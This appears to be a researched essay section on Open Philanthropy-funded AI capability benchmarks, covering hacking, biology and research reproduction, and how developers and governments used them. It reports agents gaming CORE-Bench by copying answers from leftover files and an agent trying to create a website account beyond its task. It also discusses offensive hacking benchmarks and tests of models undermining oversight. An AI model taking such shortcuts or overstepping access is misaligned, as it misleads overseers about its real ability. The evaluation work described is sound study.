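Lin and colleagues also provide the best evidence on what Cybench measures. They invited ten professionals to look for security flaws in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines, with permission, and gave several agents the same job. They scored each flaw for technical difficulty and severity. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, came second when a mixture of models supervised it, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

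On a real network, the version of ARTEMIS that used only GPT-5 ranked seventh among fifteen people and agents, while the Cybench agent using the same model ranked last. On Cybench itself, the two had scored 48.6% and 45.9%, a gap equal to one task out of 37, which Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. Cybench therefore misses much of what made ARTEMIS far better on the real network. Lin and colleagues think the difference lies in how well the agents manage long, complicated work, which a contest challenge on one machine hardly requires.

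The study has its own weaknesses. The people who built ARTEMIS designed the scoring, the sample of ten professionals was small, and the university's staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. But the Cybench agent's low rank is hard to explain by favouritism alone, since Liang and several others who built that agent also co-wrote the study.

Construct validity was therefore the weakest of the three Cs for Cybench, since a low score could be falsely reassuring. In its second call, in February 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wrote that Cybench measures "a precursor" of catastrophic hacking ability and doesn't directly test whether an agent can discover the most valuable unknown flaws. On that view, even a perfect score would not prove that a model could cause a catastrophe.

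The same document lists Cybench as an example of a challenging benchmark whose hardest tasks "take humans days to solve". The first team to solve the hardest task took just under 25 hours, though most teams would have needed longer. A task that takes good specialists a day meets the call's minimum standard of a few hours. It is harder to argue that solving one is consequential, since nobody loses anything when a flag is captured from a contest server.

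By 2026 researchers had moved to much larger tests built from real software. *CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 tasks from 188 software projects, in which an agent must prove that a described flaw exists. *ExploitGym* (Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and requires agents to turn 898 known flaws into working attacks. The targets include the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system that runs most servers) and the part of Google's Chrome browser that executes the code on web pages. With developers' safeguards switched off, leading models succeeded on "a non-trivial fraction" of the flaws.

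For such models, a perfect Cybench score added almost no information, because anyone who knows that a model can attack a browser already knows that it is good at contest puzzles. A perfect score was useful only as a sign that a model might be worth testing on something harder. Cybench can still screen smaller models cheaply, since a model that fails most of it is unlikely to do well on ExploitGym.

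ExploitGym also leaves part of the catastrophic ability untested, though the precursor problem is smaller there. The agent starts from an input already known to trigger the flaw, whereas a real attacker must first find one, then avoid detection and do damage at scale.

### Publication and the missing results

The two Stanford benchmarks and CVE-Bench are public, including their code. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that releasing Cybench might speed up the development of stronger hacking agents and bring forward the harm those agents could do. They published it anyway because defenders can use the same tools, similar work was already available, governments needed evidence, and other scientists had to be able to check the results.

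The second reason is the weakest. If every team points to the others, each release looks harmless while the total keeps growing. The argument was stronger in 2024, when the agent solved only the easiest tasks, than it would be for a capable agent. Kang's group had earlier made the opposite decision, withholding the detailed steps from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* because they judged that publishing them would do more harm than good. With CVE-Bench they released the tasks, which rely on flaws that were already public.

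No published benchmark can be traced with confidence to the other $4.5 million for cybersecurity. Most of it went to Yizheng Chen's project at Maryland and to New York University, which Open Philanthropy funded to work with an organisation called New Foundry on testing how well agents carry out cyber operations. The same is true of the smaller grants to Straumli and to Kang personally.

These teams may have published under names that nobody has connected to the grants, may not have finished, or may have given their work only to people who test models. In the second call, Coefficient Giving mentioned that testers had privately used other tasks funded by the first call, without saying which.

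## 2024 to 2026: the benchmarks of scientific and AI research

Open Philanthropy spent about $9.6 million of the listed grant money on benchmarks of research in AI and other sciences. Most of the teams have since published a benchmark that matches their grant, and several say they hope agents will get better at the work their benchmarks test.

### LAB-Bench

FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems to do science, received the largest listed grant. Rodriques (2024) announced its first result, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark (LAB-Bench), in July 2024, four months after the award, and credited Open Philanthropy with making the work possible. LAB-Bench has 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories. FutureHouse published 80% of them and kept the rest private to check whether later models had trained on the public ones, a precaution the call had not required.

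The British government's testers added the public questions to their open library of tests. Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench* page counts them as follows:

| Category | What the model has to do | Public questions |
|---|---|---|
| LitQA2 | Find an answer in the research literature | 199 |
| SuppQA | Find an answer in a paper's supplementary files | 82 |
| FigQA | Interpret a figure | 181 |
| TableQA | Interpret a table | 244 |
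| DbQA | Look up facts in biological databases | 520 |
| ProtocolQA | Work out what is wrong with a laboratory procedure | 108 |
| SeqQA | Analyse or edit DNA and protein sequences | 600 |
| Cloning Scenarios | Solve multi-step problems in copying and joining DNA | 33 |

A ProtocolQA question gives the model a laboratory procedure with a deliberate mistake. For example, the procedure might keep human cells at 27°C instead of 37°C. The model is told that the cells grew far too slowly and picks the correction from a list.

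A model can also answer any question by saying that it has insufficient information, so it gets three scores. If it attempts 72 of the 108 questions and gets 54 right, its coverage is 67%, its precision is 75%, and its accuracy, the product of the two, is 50%. A model can raise its precision by declining the hard questions, and Rodriques found that some models beat chance on the Cloning Scenarios this way without being able to work out any of the answers.

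At launch, every model did much worse than human experts in all eight categories, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowly beat the experts' precision on TableQA. The other models scored close to chance on FigQA, which people found easy.

The comparison favoured the experts, who could use any tool except an AI chatbot, while the models had no tools. Rodriques expected models with suitable tools to do much better in several categories, and to match people in some. But the human score on the Cloning Scenarios may be too low, because each scenario should take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes and the experts often decided that answering wasn't worth their time.

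By 2026 LAB-Bench had become much less useful for measuring progress. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) cites several examples of models that come close to the maximum score or beat people on parts of it, and reports that scores on the Cloning Scenarios have passed the human level. Passing that level is weak evidence that a model is better than a motivated biologist, given how the human evaluators behaved. DbQA remained difficult even for recent models.

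On a strict reading, LAB-Bench alone would not have qualified for Open Philanthropy's call for tests of agents. The call excluded tests of a model that only answers a prompt, though it would accept a set of questions if the applicant ran an agent on them. FutureHouse's launch results came from models without tools, and none of the questions would take an expert close to the few hours that the call wanted the hardest tasks to require.

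Open Philanthropy may have judged the project as a whole. Its description of the grant refers to several benchmarks of biology research over two years. Many LAB-Bench questions are also hard to answer without tools, so other testers could run agents on them.

### From questions to whole studies

The successors moved closer to the call's criteria. LABBench2 has 1,912 tasks, and most of them require the model to write its own answer. In the new cloning tasks, the model has to design a complete procedure, which a program simulates to check whether it would produce the right DNA. The same models scored 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench. They could read a figure when given it as an image, did worse when they had to find it in the full paper, and did worst when they had to find the paper first.

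FutureHouse's researchers also built BixBench (2025), which tests agents on short analyses of biological data. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) extends these tasks to the scale of a whole published study. An agent receives the study's raw data, an average of 67 gigabytes, along with a research objective and instructions on which methods to use.

For example, a study might compare which genes are active in healthy and diseased tissue. The agent must match millions of short DNA fragments to genes and count them, compare the counts between the two tissues, and work out which biological processes the genes whose counts differ belong to. A program compares each file the agent produces with the corresponding file from the published study and gives it up to 1 point. A file passes at 0.8, a threshold Koch and colleagues set with help from experts who judged whether agents' files had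 kept the original meaning. The score for a study is the share of its files that pass, so the agent gets credit for finishing part of the work.

The benchmark covers 20 studies and 138 files. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the 13 models, at 0.48, followed by Kimi K3 at 0.47 and GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.46. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.41, partly because it put some files in the wrong format on three studies. On the studies with more than 100 gigabytes of data, the average score was 0.10.

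Koch and colleagues suggest that early errors accumulate over a long analysis, though their figures only partly support this. Files three or more steps from the raw data passed 24% of the time, but files two steps away passed more often than files one step away (44% against 30%). If accumulated errors were the main problem, files one step away should have passed most often.

An attempt at one of BixBench3's 20 studies took 6.8 hours and cost $43 on average, and the longest ran for 24 hours. Running all 20 once costs about $860, and no person has to grade the results, so a company developing a research agent could easily afford to use the benchmark many times.

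BixBench3 comes close to the call's idea of a consequential task, but it leaves out much of a scientist's job. Koch and colleagues prescribe the methods because an agent that chose a different valid method would produce different files and lose marks unfairly. The score therefore measures how well an agent carries out a plan after a biologist has decided what is worth studying.

It is unclear how much of this later work the grant paid for. The acknowledgements in LABBench2 name no funder, and a two-year grant from March 2024 would have ended before either successor came out. All the BixBench3 researchers work at Edison Scientific, with which Rodriques is also affiliated. They suggest that the approach behind Kosmos, a research agent, might raise scores on their benchmark. The Kosmos paper and BixBench have the same first author, so some of the same people build both the agents and the tests.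 defun had made a similar complaint about other grants.

### CORE-Bench and the importance of the scaffold

Open Philanthropy funded Arvind Narayanan's group at Princeton, known for criticising how others test agents, to build a benchmark of AI research and development. In September 2024 the group published CORE-Bench, in which an agent has to rerun the code behind a published paper and report the results.

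*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) has 270 tasks based on 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science, with three levels of difficulty for each paper. At the easy level, the agent gets the code's output and only has to find the right number in it. At the medium level, it gets a recipe for setting up the software. At the hard level, it has only the code, the data and a short instruction file, so it must install the right libraries and work out which command to run.

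An agent solves a task only if it correctly answers every question about the results, such as what accuracy a neural network reached after ten rounds of training. Some programs give slightly different results each time, so Siegel and colleagues ran each one three times and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval. If the three runs gave accuracies of 90%, 91% and 92%, the standard formula would give a range of about 86% to 96%. The range is wide because three runs give little information about how much the results vary, but only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that change between runs.

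The best agent at launch used GPT-4o and solved 60% of the easy tasks, 58% of the medium ones and 21% of the hard ones. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, solved only 7% of the hard tasks with the same model. The Princeton team tripled that score with a few days' work, mostly by adding hints to the prompt.

All the papers came from CodeOcean, a website where researchers share code that other people can run. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this choice because it favours papers that are already reproducible. Siegel and colleagues knew this, but checking a paper from elsewhere can take hours, and they didn't need irreproducible papers to test whether agents could run code. However, a high score on such papers is weaker evidence of how agents would handle the large share of published code that doesn't work.

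In November 2025 the group tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the 45 hard test tasks. The model scored 42% with the scaffold the group had built for CORE-Bench and 33% with its general-purpose one, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, a page on the group's leaderboard. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, and it scored close to the maximum after he corrected a few grading errors. Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the group had spent three days checking the result and agreed with it.

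For about a week, one of the most careful groups in the field had a published score that was less than half of what the model could achieve. A policymaker relying on it would have thought that agents were still far from reproducing research reliably. The episode supports the argument that skilled agent builders make better testers, and it shows why the call was right to emphasize baseline agents. Even a good baseline goes out of date as models improve, because hints and limits that helped an older model can hold back a newer one.

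The group had already drawn attention to scaffolds. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. They found that letting a model reason for longer lowered its accuracy in most cases. They wanted researchers to pay less attention to agents that do very well on benchmarks and more to agents that work reliably in the real world.

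### What was left to learn from a solved benchmark

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) thanked Coefficient Giving for its support, which the original CORE-Bench paper had not mentioned. They read the records of successful agents' runs and found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that agents could solve by a shortcut. The typical shortcut was to copy the answer from a file left over from an earlier run, without running anything. Most of these faults went unnoticed in 2024 because weaker agents rarely got far enough to run into them.

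The corrected version has 39 tasks, 29 of them from the original 45. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39, and several others solved 38. Two agents solved all 19 additional tasks, which came mostly from physics and engineering. Results still depended heavily on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 solved 37 tasks in OpenAI's own programming agent but only 20 in the group's scaffold, the same one Claude Opus 4.6 had used to solve all 39.

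Nadgir and colleagues also tested whether high scores mean that agents save researchers time. Five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science, in 25 sessions alone and 25 with an agent. They took 2.11 times as long without the agent. In 19 of the sessions with an agent, it did all the work apart from some initial setup. Five of the solo sessions reached the three-hour limit, so the true difference is probably larger.

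The experiment was small, and the participants, who were also its authors, knew when they had an agent. But it is the most direct evidence from any of these projects on the question the call began with, whether benchmark scores translate into effects on real work. It has the form of the randomised trials that Open Philanthropy asked for in the companion call. Its result agreed with the benchmark score, perhaps because running somebody else's code is a narrow task that a benchmark can copy almost exactly.

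### Tests of AI research

*RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can go beyond reproducing a published experiment and change it to investigate a new idea. Its team includes Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster, who led the Boston University project on how well LLMs do academic machine learning research, so the grant very probably paid for RExBench.

In each of the benchmark's 12 tasks, an agent extends an existing paper by editing its code, following instructions written by an expert. If a paper tested whether a model can learn a grammatical rule, for instance, the extension might test whether a larger model learns it from fewer examples. A program then runs the edited code and checks whether the results meet set criteria. The extensions are new, so an agent can't have memorised the answers from the original papers.

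In the April 2026 version, the best of 12 agents succeeded about 33% of the time. With extra hints from people, the best score was below 44%. Each task is worth more than eight points, so the hints helped with about one additional task. Some of the agents used OpenHands, formerly OpenDevin, the software at the centre of the forum dispute over Graham Neubig's grant.

Newer models may do better. Edwards later ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two tasks, three times each with the old and new versions of the test software, to check that both gave the same results. The model succeeded in five of six attempts with the old version and all six with the new. Two of the 12 tasks are too few for an overall score, and he may have picked easier ones.

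The Algorithmic Research Group's *ML Research Benchmark* (2024) draws its seven tasks from competitions at machine learning conferences rather than from papers. The tasks include training a model efficiently, training one on little data, and making one smaller without losing too much quality. Agents could follow the complicated instructions and produce a basic working result, but they rarely improved it by experimenting, studying the results and trying again. The paper came out in October 2024, two months after the group's grant, so Matthew Kenney's earlier grant probably paid for much of the work.

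Florian Tramèr's grant was for a test of whether agents can break published defences for AI systems. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) matches this description closely. The defences are meant to protect image-recognition programs against adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that make the program misidentify them. The agent must write an attack on each defence. An attack's score is the percentage of images it makes the program misidentify.

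This is one of the few funded tests in which the task is itself research. Specialists publish papers about breaking such defences, so an agent that did well would be producing publishable work, and the test's realism would not be in dispute. According to the benchmark's paper, the skill is also easier than breaking into ordinary computer systems, and the benchmark gives a lower bound on a model's ability to attack other AI systems.

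In a two-year experiment funded by Open Philanthropy, Hashimoto's group at Stanford studied how to come up with research ideas, the part of research that the other tests leave out. No program can grade an idea, so people have to either rate the proposals, ideally without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them, or carry them out and see which ones work. Rating is much cheaper, but reviewers may mistake an unusual idea for a good one. The request for proposals had allowed for human judgement in cases like this.

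By 2026, many other teams had built similar tests. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* (2026) surveys tests of AI research ability and lists RExBench beside others such as EXP-Bench, which uses experiments from 51 published AI papers, MLGym, with 13 research tasks, and MLRC-Bench, with seven research problems. If Open Philanthropy had funded none of its tests, developers and the people who monitor AI progress would still have had several to choose from. The grants therefore probably caused less acceleration and provided less information than they would have in 2023, when MLAgentBench was one of the few tests of this kind.

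### Replication and the Center for Open Science

The Center for Open Science is an American nonprofit known for repeating published experiments to see whether the findings hold up. In describing its two-year grant to the Center, Open Philanthropy listed three abilities to test: evaluating, replicating and conducting research.

Replication is harder than the reproduction that CORE-Bench tests. An agent reproduces a finding by running the original code on the original data, but replicates it by testing the same claim again, usually with different data. Suppose an agent repeats a study that found people give more to charity after seeing a photograph of one child, and the agent finds no effect. Either the original finding was wrong or the agent made a mistake, and comparing the two results doesn't show which. The benchmark's builders need to know how the replication should have turned out, and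 the best guide is a careful replication by people.

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026), published in February, tests agents on replicating studies in the social and behavioural sciences. Its researchers come from the Center, Notre Dame, Old Dominion and Pennsylvania State, the four institutions that Wu had named as sharing the funded project, and include Tim Errington, one of the project's leaders. The benchmark appeared 19 months after the award and is almost certainly a product of the grant. It most directly covers the second of the three abilities. Testing whether agents can conduct original research would require another kind of task, because there would be no earlier study to compare the results with.

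### What the grantees say about speeding up research

Cotra had treated acceleration as the main drawback of the request for proposals, but several grantees describe faster progress as the purpose of their benchmarks.

In his announcement, Rodriques said that LAB-Bench "should help us measure progress towards" FutureHouse's goal of automating scientific research. He thought the questions might be useful to model developers, and that the Cloning Scenarios could measure the potential of AI to "augment (or, depending on your outlook, displace) human labor in science". He did not discuss whether the questions might speed up the development of dangerous abilities. Laurent and colleagues hoped that LABBench2 would help advance AI tools for research, and gave developers a list of weaknesses to fix.

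FutureHouse's case is easier to defend than it first appears, because Cotra was worried about faster progress towards powerful AI, and an agent that finds a treatment sooner does not bring that any closer. But fixing some of the weaknesses on the list, such as those in searching for documents and extracting information from them, would also give a developer a better agent for lawyers and programmers.

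Siegel and colleagues built CORE-Bench "to spur the development of useful agents" and regarded the ability to reproduce research as a necessary step towards agents that do new research. Their discussion of safety focused on the risk that agents might take unwanted actions on the internet. One of their agents had tried to create an account on CodeOcean to look for missing information, so they blocked the site.

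By 2026 the group had become more wary of how developers used benchmarks. Nadgir and colleagues warned that developers who repeatedly adjust an agent to one benchmark may raise its score without making it better at anything else. They saw this as a measurement problem. From Cotra's point of view it would be partly good news, since an agent that has only learned the quirks of a test doesn't bring powerful AI closer. She would worry if a developer's agent improved on CORE-Bench and also became better at research.

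The Stanford team behind Cybench had at least weighed the harm of publishing its tests before going ahead. This came more naturally for hacking, where anyone can see how an agent might cause damage, than for biology or reproducing papers, where most scientists consider faster work a benefit. Open Philanthropy must have known FutureHouse's aims, because it stated them in its own description of the grant, and it evidently thought the group was worth funding anyway.

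## 2024 to 2026: use in risk assessment, and the second call

Open Philanthropy accepted the risk of speeding up AI because it expected governments, companies and experts who disagreed with one another to learn from the benchmarks. Within months, the US AI Safety Institute was using two of them, LAB-Bench and Cybench. It ran both on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024, and on OpenAI's o1 before its release that December. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy issued its second call, a request for proposals for work on capability evaluations. The foundation cited the government tests as progress but wrote that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

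### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Anthropic and OpenAI gave the American and British institutes a limited period of access before each release. Staff first tested each model on practice tasks and checked the results for faults in the prompts or software that held the model back. They fixed these faults and then ran the full tests.

In its second call, Open Philanthropy said both US AISI and UK AISI had used LAB-Bench and Cybench, but only US AISI reported doing so. The institutes' account of the Claude test (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes the UK hacking test as a separate set of 47 challenges, 32 of them private. UK AISI also tested biology but did not publish its findings.

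For its main biology results, US AISI used five of LAB-Bench's eight categories, leaving out the three that depend on searching papers or databases. It made the models answer every question. The human experts had been free to decline questions, so US AISI gave them the credit that random guessing would have earned on those they declined. An expert who answered 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly and declined 20 would score 65%. In two categories the experts had used software, and US AISI gave the models some too, including packages for analysing DNA sequences and simulating cloning.

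On Cybench, each model had ten attempts at each task and up to 100 messages per attempt. The table shows the results for the two models, including those that US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published for o1. The LAB-Bench rows compare each model with the human experts.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| SeqQA, with software | slightly better | weaker |
| TableQA | similar | similar |
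| Cloning Scenarios, with software | much weaker | weaker |
| ProtocolQA | much weaker | weaker |
| FigQA | much weaker | weaker |
| Cybench tasks solved at least once in ten attempts | 32.5% | 45% |
| Best comparison model on Cybench | 35% | 35% |

The Cybench score depends heavily on the number of attempts. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task in one attempt has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.8^10). US AISI counted repeated attempts because a user can often check at once whether the agent has succeeded, and try again if it hasn't.

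Longer attempts also raised scores. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved an average of 25.3% of tasks per attempt, compared with 17.5% when the Stanford team tested it with a limit of 15 steps. US AISI found that cutting its limit to 15 significantly lowered every model's score. In the Stanford tests, no model working without guidance solved a task that took the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. With 100 messages and ten attempts, all four models in the first government test solved one that had taken people 75 minutes. The 11-minute ceiling was therefore partly due to the original agent's limits, and a policymaker who relied on it would have underestimated models already on sale.

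The upgraded Claude's score was within the margin of error of the best comparison model's. When US AISI tested it again for the o1 report, it solved one more task and scored 35%, which shows roughly how far a score on 40 tasks can move by chance or through small changes to the agent. The result for o1 is more convincing because o1 solved every task that any other model solved, plus three cryptography tasks that no other model solved, one of them in all ten attempts.

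US AISI also tested whether models did well on LAB-Bench by ruling out bad options instead of working out the answer. It rewrote five kinds of SeqQA question, 40 of each, so that the model had to supply its own answer. Scores generally fell. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one, such as a DNA length of 380 where the right answer was 379, so its lower score understates how much it understood. On the Cloning Scenarios, US AISI put each question to o1 twenty times and took the most frequent answer, which raised o1's score to match the human experts.

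US AISI used MLAgentBench to test AI research ability. The benchmark was not a product of the call, but Open Philanthropy had listed it as an example for applicants.

### Whether anything depended on the scores

Both companies released their models. The institutes had given each developer their early findings before release, so the developers could have made changes privately in response, but the institutes attached no consequence to any score. In both reports, the institutes warned readers not to treat the results as an indication that a model was "safe or appropriate for release".

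The warning was reasonable given what the tests measured. US AISI thought multiple-choice questions were useful mainly when a model did much worse than trained experts. Once a model matches experts, testers need other evidence, such as trials in which people attempt laboratory tasks with its help. US AISI had no such trials and remained uncertain what o1's biology abilities meant for real-world risk. It also noted that LAB-Bench tests ordinary research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons, so even a poor score was only partly reassuring.

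How reassuring the scores were also depended on which test a government used. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first matched AISI's own expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and later exceeded it by up to 60%. In December 2024, o1 was behind the experts in four of the five LAB-Bench categories. Reading a figure or planning a cloning procedure is a different skill from answering questions about a field, so the two results are compatible, but an official who saw only one would have come away with the wrong overall picture.

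Some people used the scores in political argument. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, cited the Claude results in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* as a reason to value the institute's work, saying that the model could match experts when it had bioinformatics tools. That was true on SeqQA, but on the Cloning Scenarios the tools had no clear effect and the model stayed far behind the experts.

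Open Philanthropy announced the second call on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* (2025). A commenter argued that nobody could draw "decision-relevant conclusions" from tests like Cybench, and that better tests would only inform ineffective rules because the leading companies' safety frameworks were "safety-washing". The post's author replied that such tests provide some evidence about catastrophic risk, and that companies' safety policies and wider governance proposals already drew on them. The author did not think voluntary frameworks should govern decisions in the long run, and conceded that tests would have to be harder and more robust before anyone could rely on them.

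The evidence from 2024 favors the commenter, because neither government report connects a score to a decision. But the author was arguing about rules that did not exist yet, and a government needs a test before it can write such a rule. In Cotra's survey, Soares had made much the same objection as the commenter when he doubted that anyone had a workable plan for what to do once tests revealed dangerous abilities.

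### Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic used Cybench in the risk assessments it publishes in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, its risks and the tests run on it. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic listed Cybench as one of six sets of hacking tests. The other five covered web security, cryptography, exploitation, reverse engineering and networks.

The card has a section on determining the model's safety level for AI research but none for hacking. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an essay on the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's responsible scaling policy had no formal threshold for hacking ability at any safety level. No Cybench score could therefore have triggered stricter safeguards under the policy by itself.

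By then, models could solve nearly all of Cybench. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of the tasks when it had 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic wrote in the model's card that it could no longer use current benchmarks to track progress in hacking. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model had solved all 35 of the tasks Anthropic was able to run, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic called Cybench "no longer sufficiently informative" about leading models and was considering whether to keep reporting scores on tests of this kind. It had also found grading errors that marked some successful answers as failures, so some of its earlier published scores had been too low.

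Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, releasing it only to selected partners, who would use it to secure their own software. The model's Cybench score of 100% could not have justified this restriction, because Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released generally, had the same score.

Other tests did separate the two models. On CyberGym, the larger collection of real flaws, Mythos Preview reproduced 83% and Opus 4.6 reproduced 67%. Anthropic also built a test from flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Each attempt started from one of 50 kinds of crash, and the model had to turn a crash into an attack that could run its own code. Each attempt scored 0 for no progress, 0.5 for partial control and 1 for success. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred earlier attempts, and Mythos Preview did far better.

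The Firefox test was also flawed, because almost every successful attack used the same two bugs. Anthropic removed them and ran the test again. Mythos Preview still did best, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved. Anthropic suspected that Sonnet had been wasting attempts on the two bugs, which it recognised as the best ones but could not exploit. Anthropic discovered this by reading some of the records, and an average score over 250 attempts would not have shown it.

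Outside testers gave Mythos Preview simulated company networks to break into. It completed one that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other leading model had done. It failed on another that imitated industrial control systems. The networks had no active defenders, so the results apply to poorly protected organisations.

Anthropic had run into a similar problem in its assessment of AI research. It concluded, mainly from its staff's daily use of the model, that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. It admitted that the basis for this judgement was hard to show to outsiders, because the model did very well on tasks clear enough to serve as formal tests.

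*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a LessWrong essay about the previous card, had already accused Anthropic of proceeding "on the basis of vibes". It argued that when a model passes every test for a dangerous property, the developer should either presume that the model has it or accept that the tests were inadequate. That rule is sound for a test that claims to detect danger, but applying it to Cybench would have meant treating skill at contest puzzles as proof of catastrophic ability, which even the funder did not claim. The drawback of Anthropic's approach is that the public has to trust the impressions of its employees, and Open Philanthropy had wanted benchmarks to avoid this.

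FigQA, one part of LAB-Bench, remained in use, but Anthropic used it to measure how well its model reads images. Mythos Preview scored 79.7% on FigQA without tools, according to *Section 6*, an online summary of the capabilities chapter in the model's card. When FutureHouse launched LAB-Bench, most models scored close to chance on those questions.

### Agreement among experts

Open Philanthropy also wanted to bring disagreeing experts together, and the Forecasting Research Institute provided the evidence that benchmarks could do this. In its 2022 tournament, the worried and sceptical groups agreed about future scores on MATH and MMLU, so those scores could not show which group was right about extinction. In the later project, which the call described as an adversarial collaboration, the groups disagreed about whether testers would find by 2030 that models could replicate and survive on their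 own. The worried group put the chance at 28.3% and the sceptics at 1%.

Given these forecasts, someone who initially thinks the two groups equally likely to be right should become about 97% confident in the worried group if testers make the finding (28.3 divided by 29.3). If 2030 arrives without it, they should become only 58% confident in the sceptics (99 divided by 170.7), because the worried group also thought the finding unlikely.

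According to the call, strong scores would alarm sceptics and weak scores would reassure people who were worried. On this question, strong scores would shift opinion much more than weak ones. Weak scores on a different test could be more reassuring, but only if worried experts had predicted high scores on it.

For a benchmark to work this way, both sides have to commit to forecasts before the scores come in. Open Philanthropy invited such work in its companion call, *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*. It said it was especially interested in conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen in the world if agents reached a certain score on a benchmark. An example would be the chance that AI-run attacks cause a billion dollars of damage within two years of an agent solving all of Cybench. If sceptics and worried experts gave the same answer, the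 benchmark would have helped them agree. If they gave very different answers, they would still disagree about as much after a perfect score.

Open Philanthropy closed the companion call on 3 May 2024 after awarding $2 million, 8% of what it spent on the benchmarks. The money also had to cover any good trials, polls and case studies that applicants proposed, and the foundation had warned that it would probably reject a larger share of these proposals.

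The grants included funding for a forthcoming panel of experts who would forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects. Open Philanthropy did not name the panel in its closing notice. The Forecasting Research Institute would have been a natural choice to run it, since the companion call named the institute's 2022 tournament as a model for proposals, but this is only a guess from the wording.

In February 2025, fifteen months after the call, Open Philanthropy began the second call with almost the same description of the dispute between experts.

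The optimistic forecasts it cited had become more definite. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, believed his company was on track to build human-level AI by 2030, and his colleague Shane Legg gave it a 50% chance by 2028.

Open Philanthropy also illustrated the disagreement with a 2023 survey of machine learning researchers. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2048, but gave the same chance to every occupation being automated only by 2120. An occupation consists of tasks, so the 72-year gap probably reflects how the researchers understood the two questions more than any belief about technology. Some of the disagreement that benchmarks were supposed to settle may also come from how people understand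 the questions, and test scores cannot resolve that part.

The dispute persisted in early 2025, but this is weak evidence against the call's approach because LAB-Bench and Cybench had been public for only about half a year and many of the other grantees had yet to publish anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which Open Philanthropy quoted in its notes, gives a better reason for doubt. It attributed the disagreement about losing control of AI to uncertainty about what future systems will be able to do and whether they will use those abilities against people. Capability tests address only the first uncertainty. The forum commenter went further and called the arguments about capabilities a cover for "performative" disagreements about risk. The announcement's author replied that in their experience many sceptics hold their views sincerely.

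Even people who followed the scores closely could find them a poor guide to agents' usefulness and economic effects. Cotra had seen agents improve faster than she expected on tasks lasting a few hours, but they were less useful to most people than she had predicted. Sceptics could have accepted all of those scores and still believed they had been right to doubt the economic effects.

### What Open Philanthropy asked for the second time

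Open Philanthropy put its conclusions from the first round into the terms of the second call, which Catherine Brewer drafted with Alex Lawsen. Applications were due on 1 April 2025, and on 14 April the foundation directed late applicants to its general AI governance programme. The table compares the second call's terms with those of the 2023 call.

| | The call (November 2023) | The second call (February 2025) |
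|---|---|---|
| What the tasks should matter for | Any work with a massive economic effect or serious risks | Specific ways in which AI could cause a global catastrophe |
| Hardest tasks | A few hours or more for a typical expert | Probably days or more for world-class experts |
| Continuous scale | One of the three main criteria | A bonus |
| Private test set | Not required | Expected as good scientific practice |
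| Rigour | Applicants could sacrifice some of it | A necessary criterion |
| Other work covered | None | The science of evaluation, and access for outside testers |
| Size of grants | $0.3 million to $3 million | $0.2 million to $5 million |
| Risk that the benchmarks speed up AI | Acknowledged, with a link to the survey | Not discussed |

Open Philanthropy named four abilities it wanted to test: doing AI research, adapting to unfamiliar opponents and environments, undermining human oversight, and hacking. Applicants could propose others if they could show that a catastrophe would depend on them. Office work, which had been part of the first round, no longer qualified unless an applicant could show the same.

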